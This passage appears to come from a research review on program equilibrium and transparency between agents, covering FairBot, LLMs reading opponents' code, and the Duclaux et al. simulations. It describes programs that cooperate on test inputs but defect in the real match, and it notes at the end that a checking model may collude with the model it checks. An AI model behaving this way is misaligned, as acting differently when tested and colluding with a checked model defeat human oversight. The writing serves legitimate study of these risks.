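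The paper presents FairBot and Löb's theorem as background, but its own method has no comparable guarantee. A language model that reads a program may wrongly predict that it will cooperate, and a programmer might write code that misleads the model. The paper reports success in several coordination games, where players do best by matching their choices, and in a grid world where agents collect food together. The players in these tasks mostly want the same outcome, so the tasks are a weak test of whether a program will cooperate when it could gain by defecting. The paper credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner as the first to use language models in this way. Their *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (NeurIPS 2025) studied how language models play when they can see each other's source code.

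People often can't see a model's code. They may only be able to query it, or know which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues study this situation with programs that receive a list of possible opponents and the probability of each. Their version of FairBot_k tries to prove that each possible opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates if the ones for which it finds a proof have a total probability of at least α. This program can be exploited because the actual opponent may be one for which it found no proof.

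They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent, the pure equilibria between programs produce only the outcomes of the original game's pure equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The condition holds, for instance, if an opponent can only test a program on certain inputs, because the player can submit one that cooperates on all of those inputs and defects in the real match.

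The rest of their evidence comes from simulations with eight short programs and no language models. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it gets the opponent's exact identity. In one set of runs with α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. With α = 1, full cooperation required complete transparency.

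Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase cooperation between advanced language models too, but they haven't tested this. They don't think more cooperation is always good, because a model whose job is to check another's work may collude with it against the people who rely on the check.
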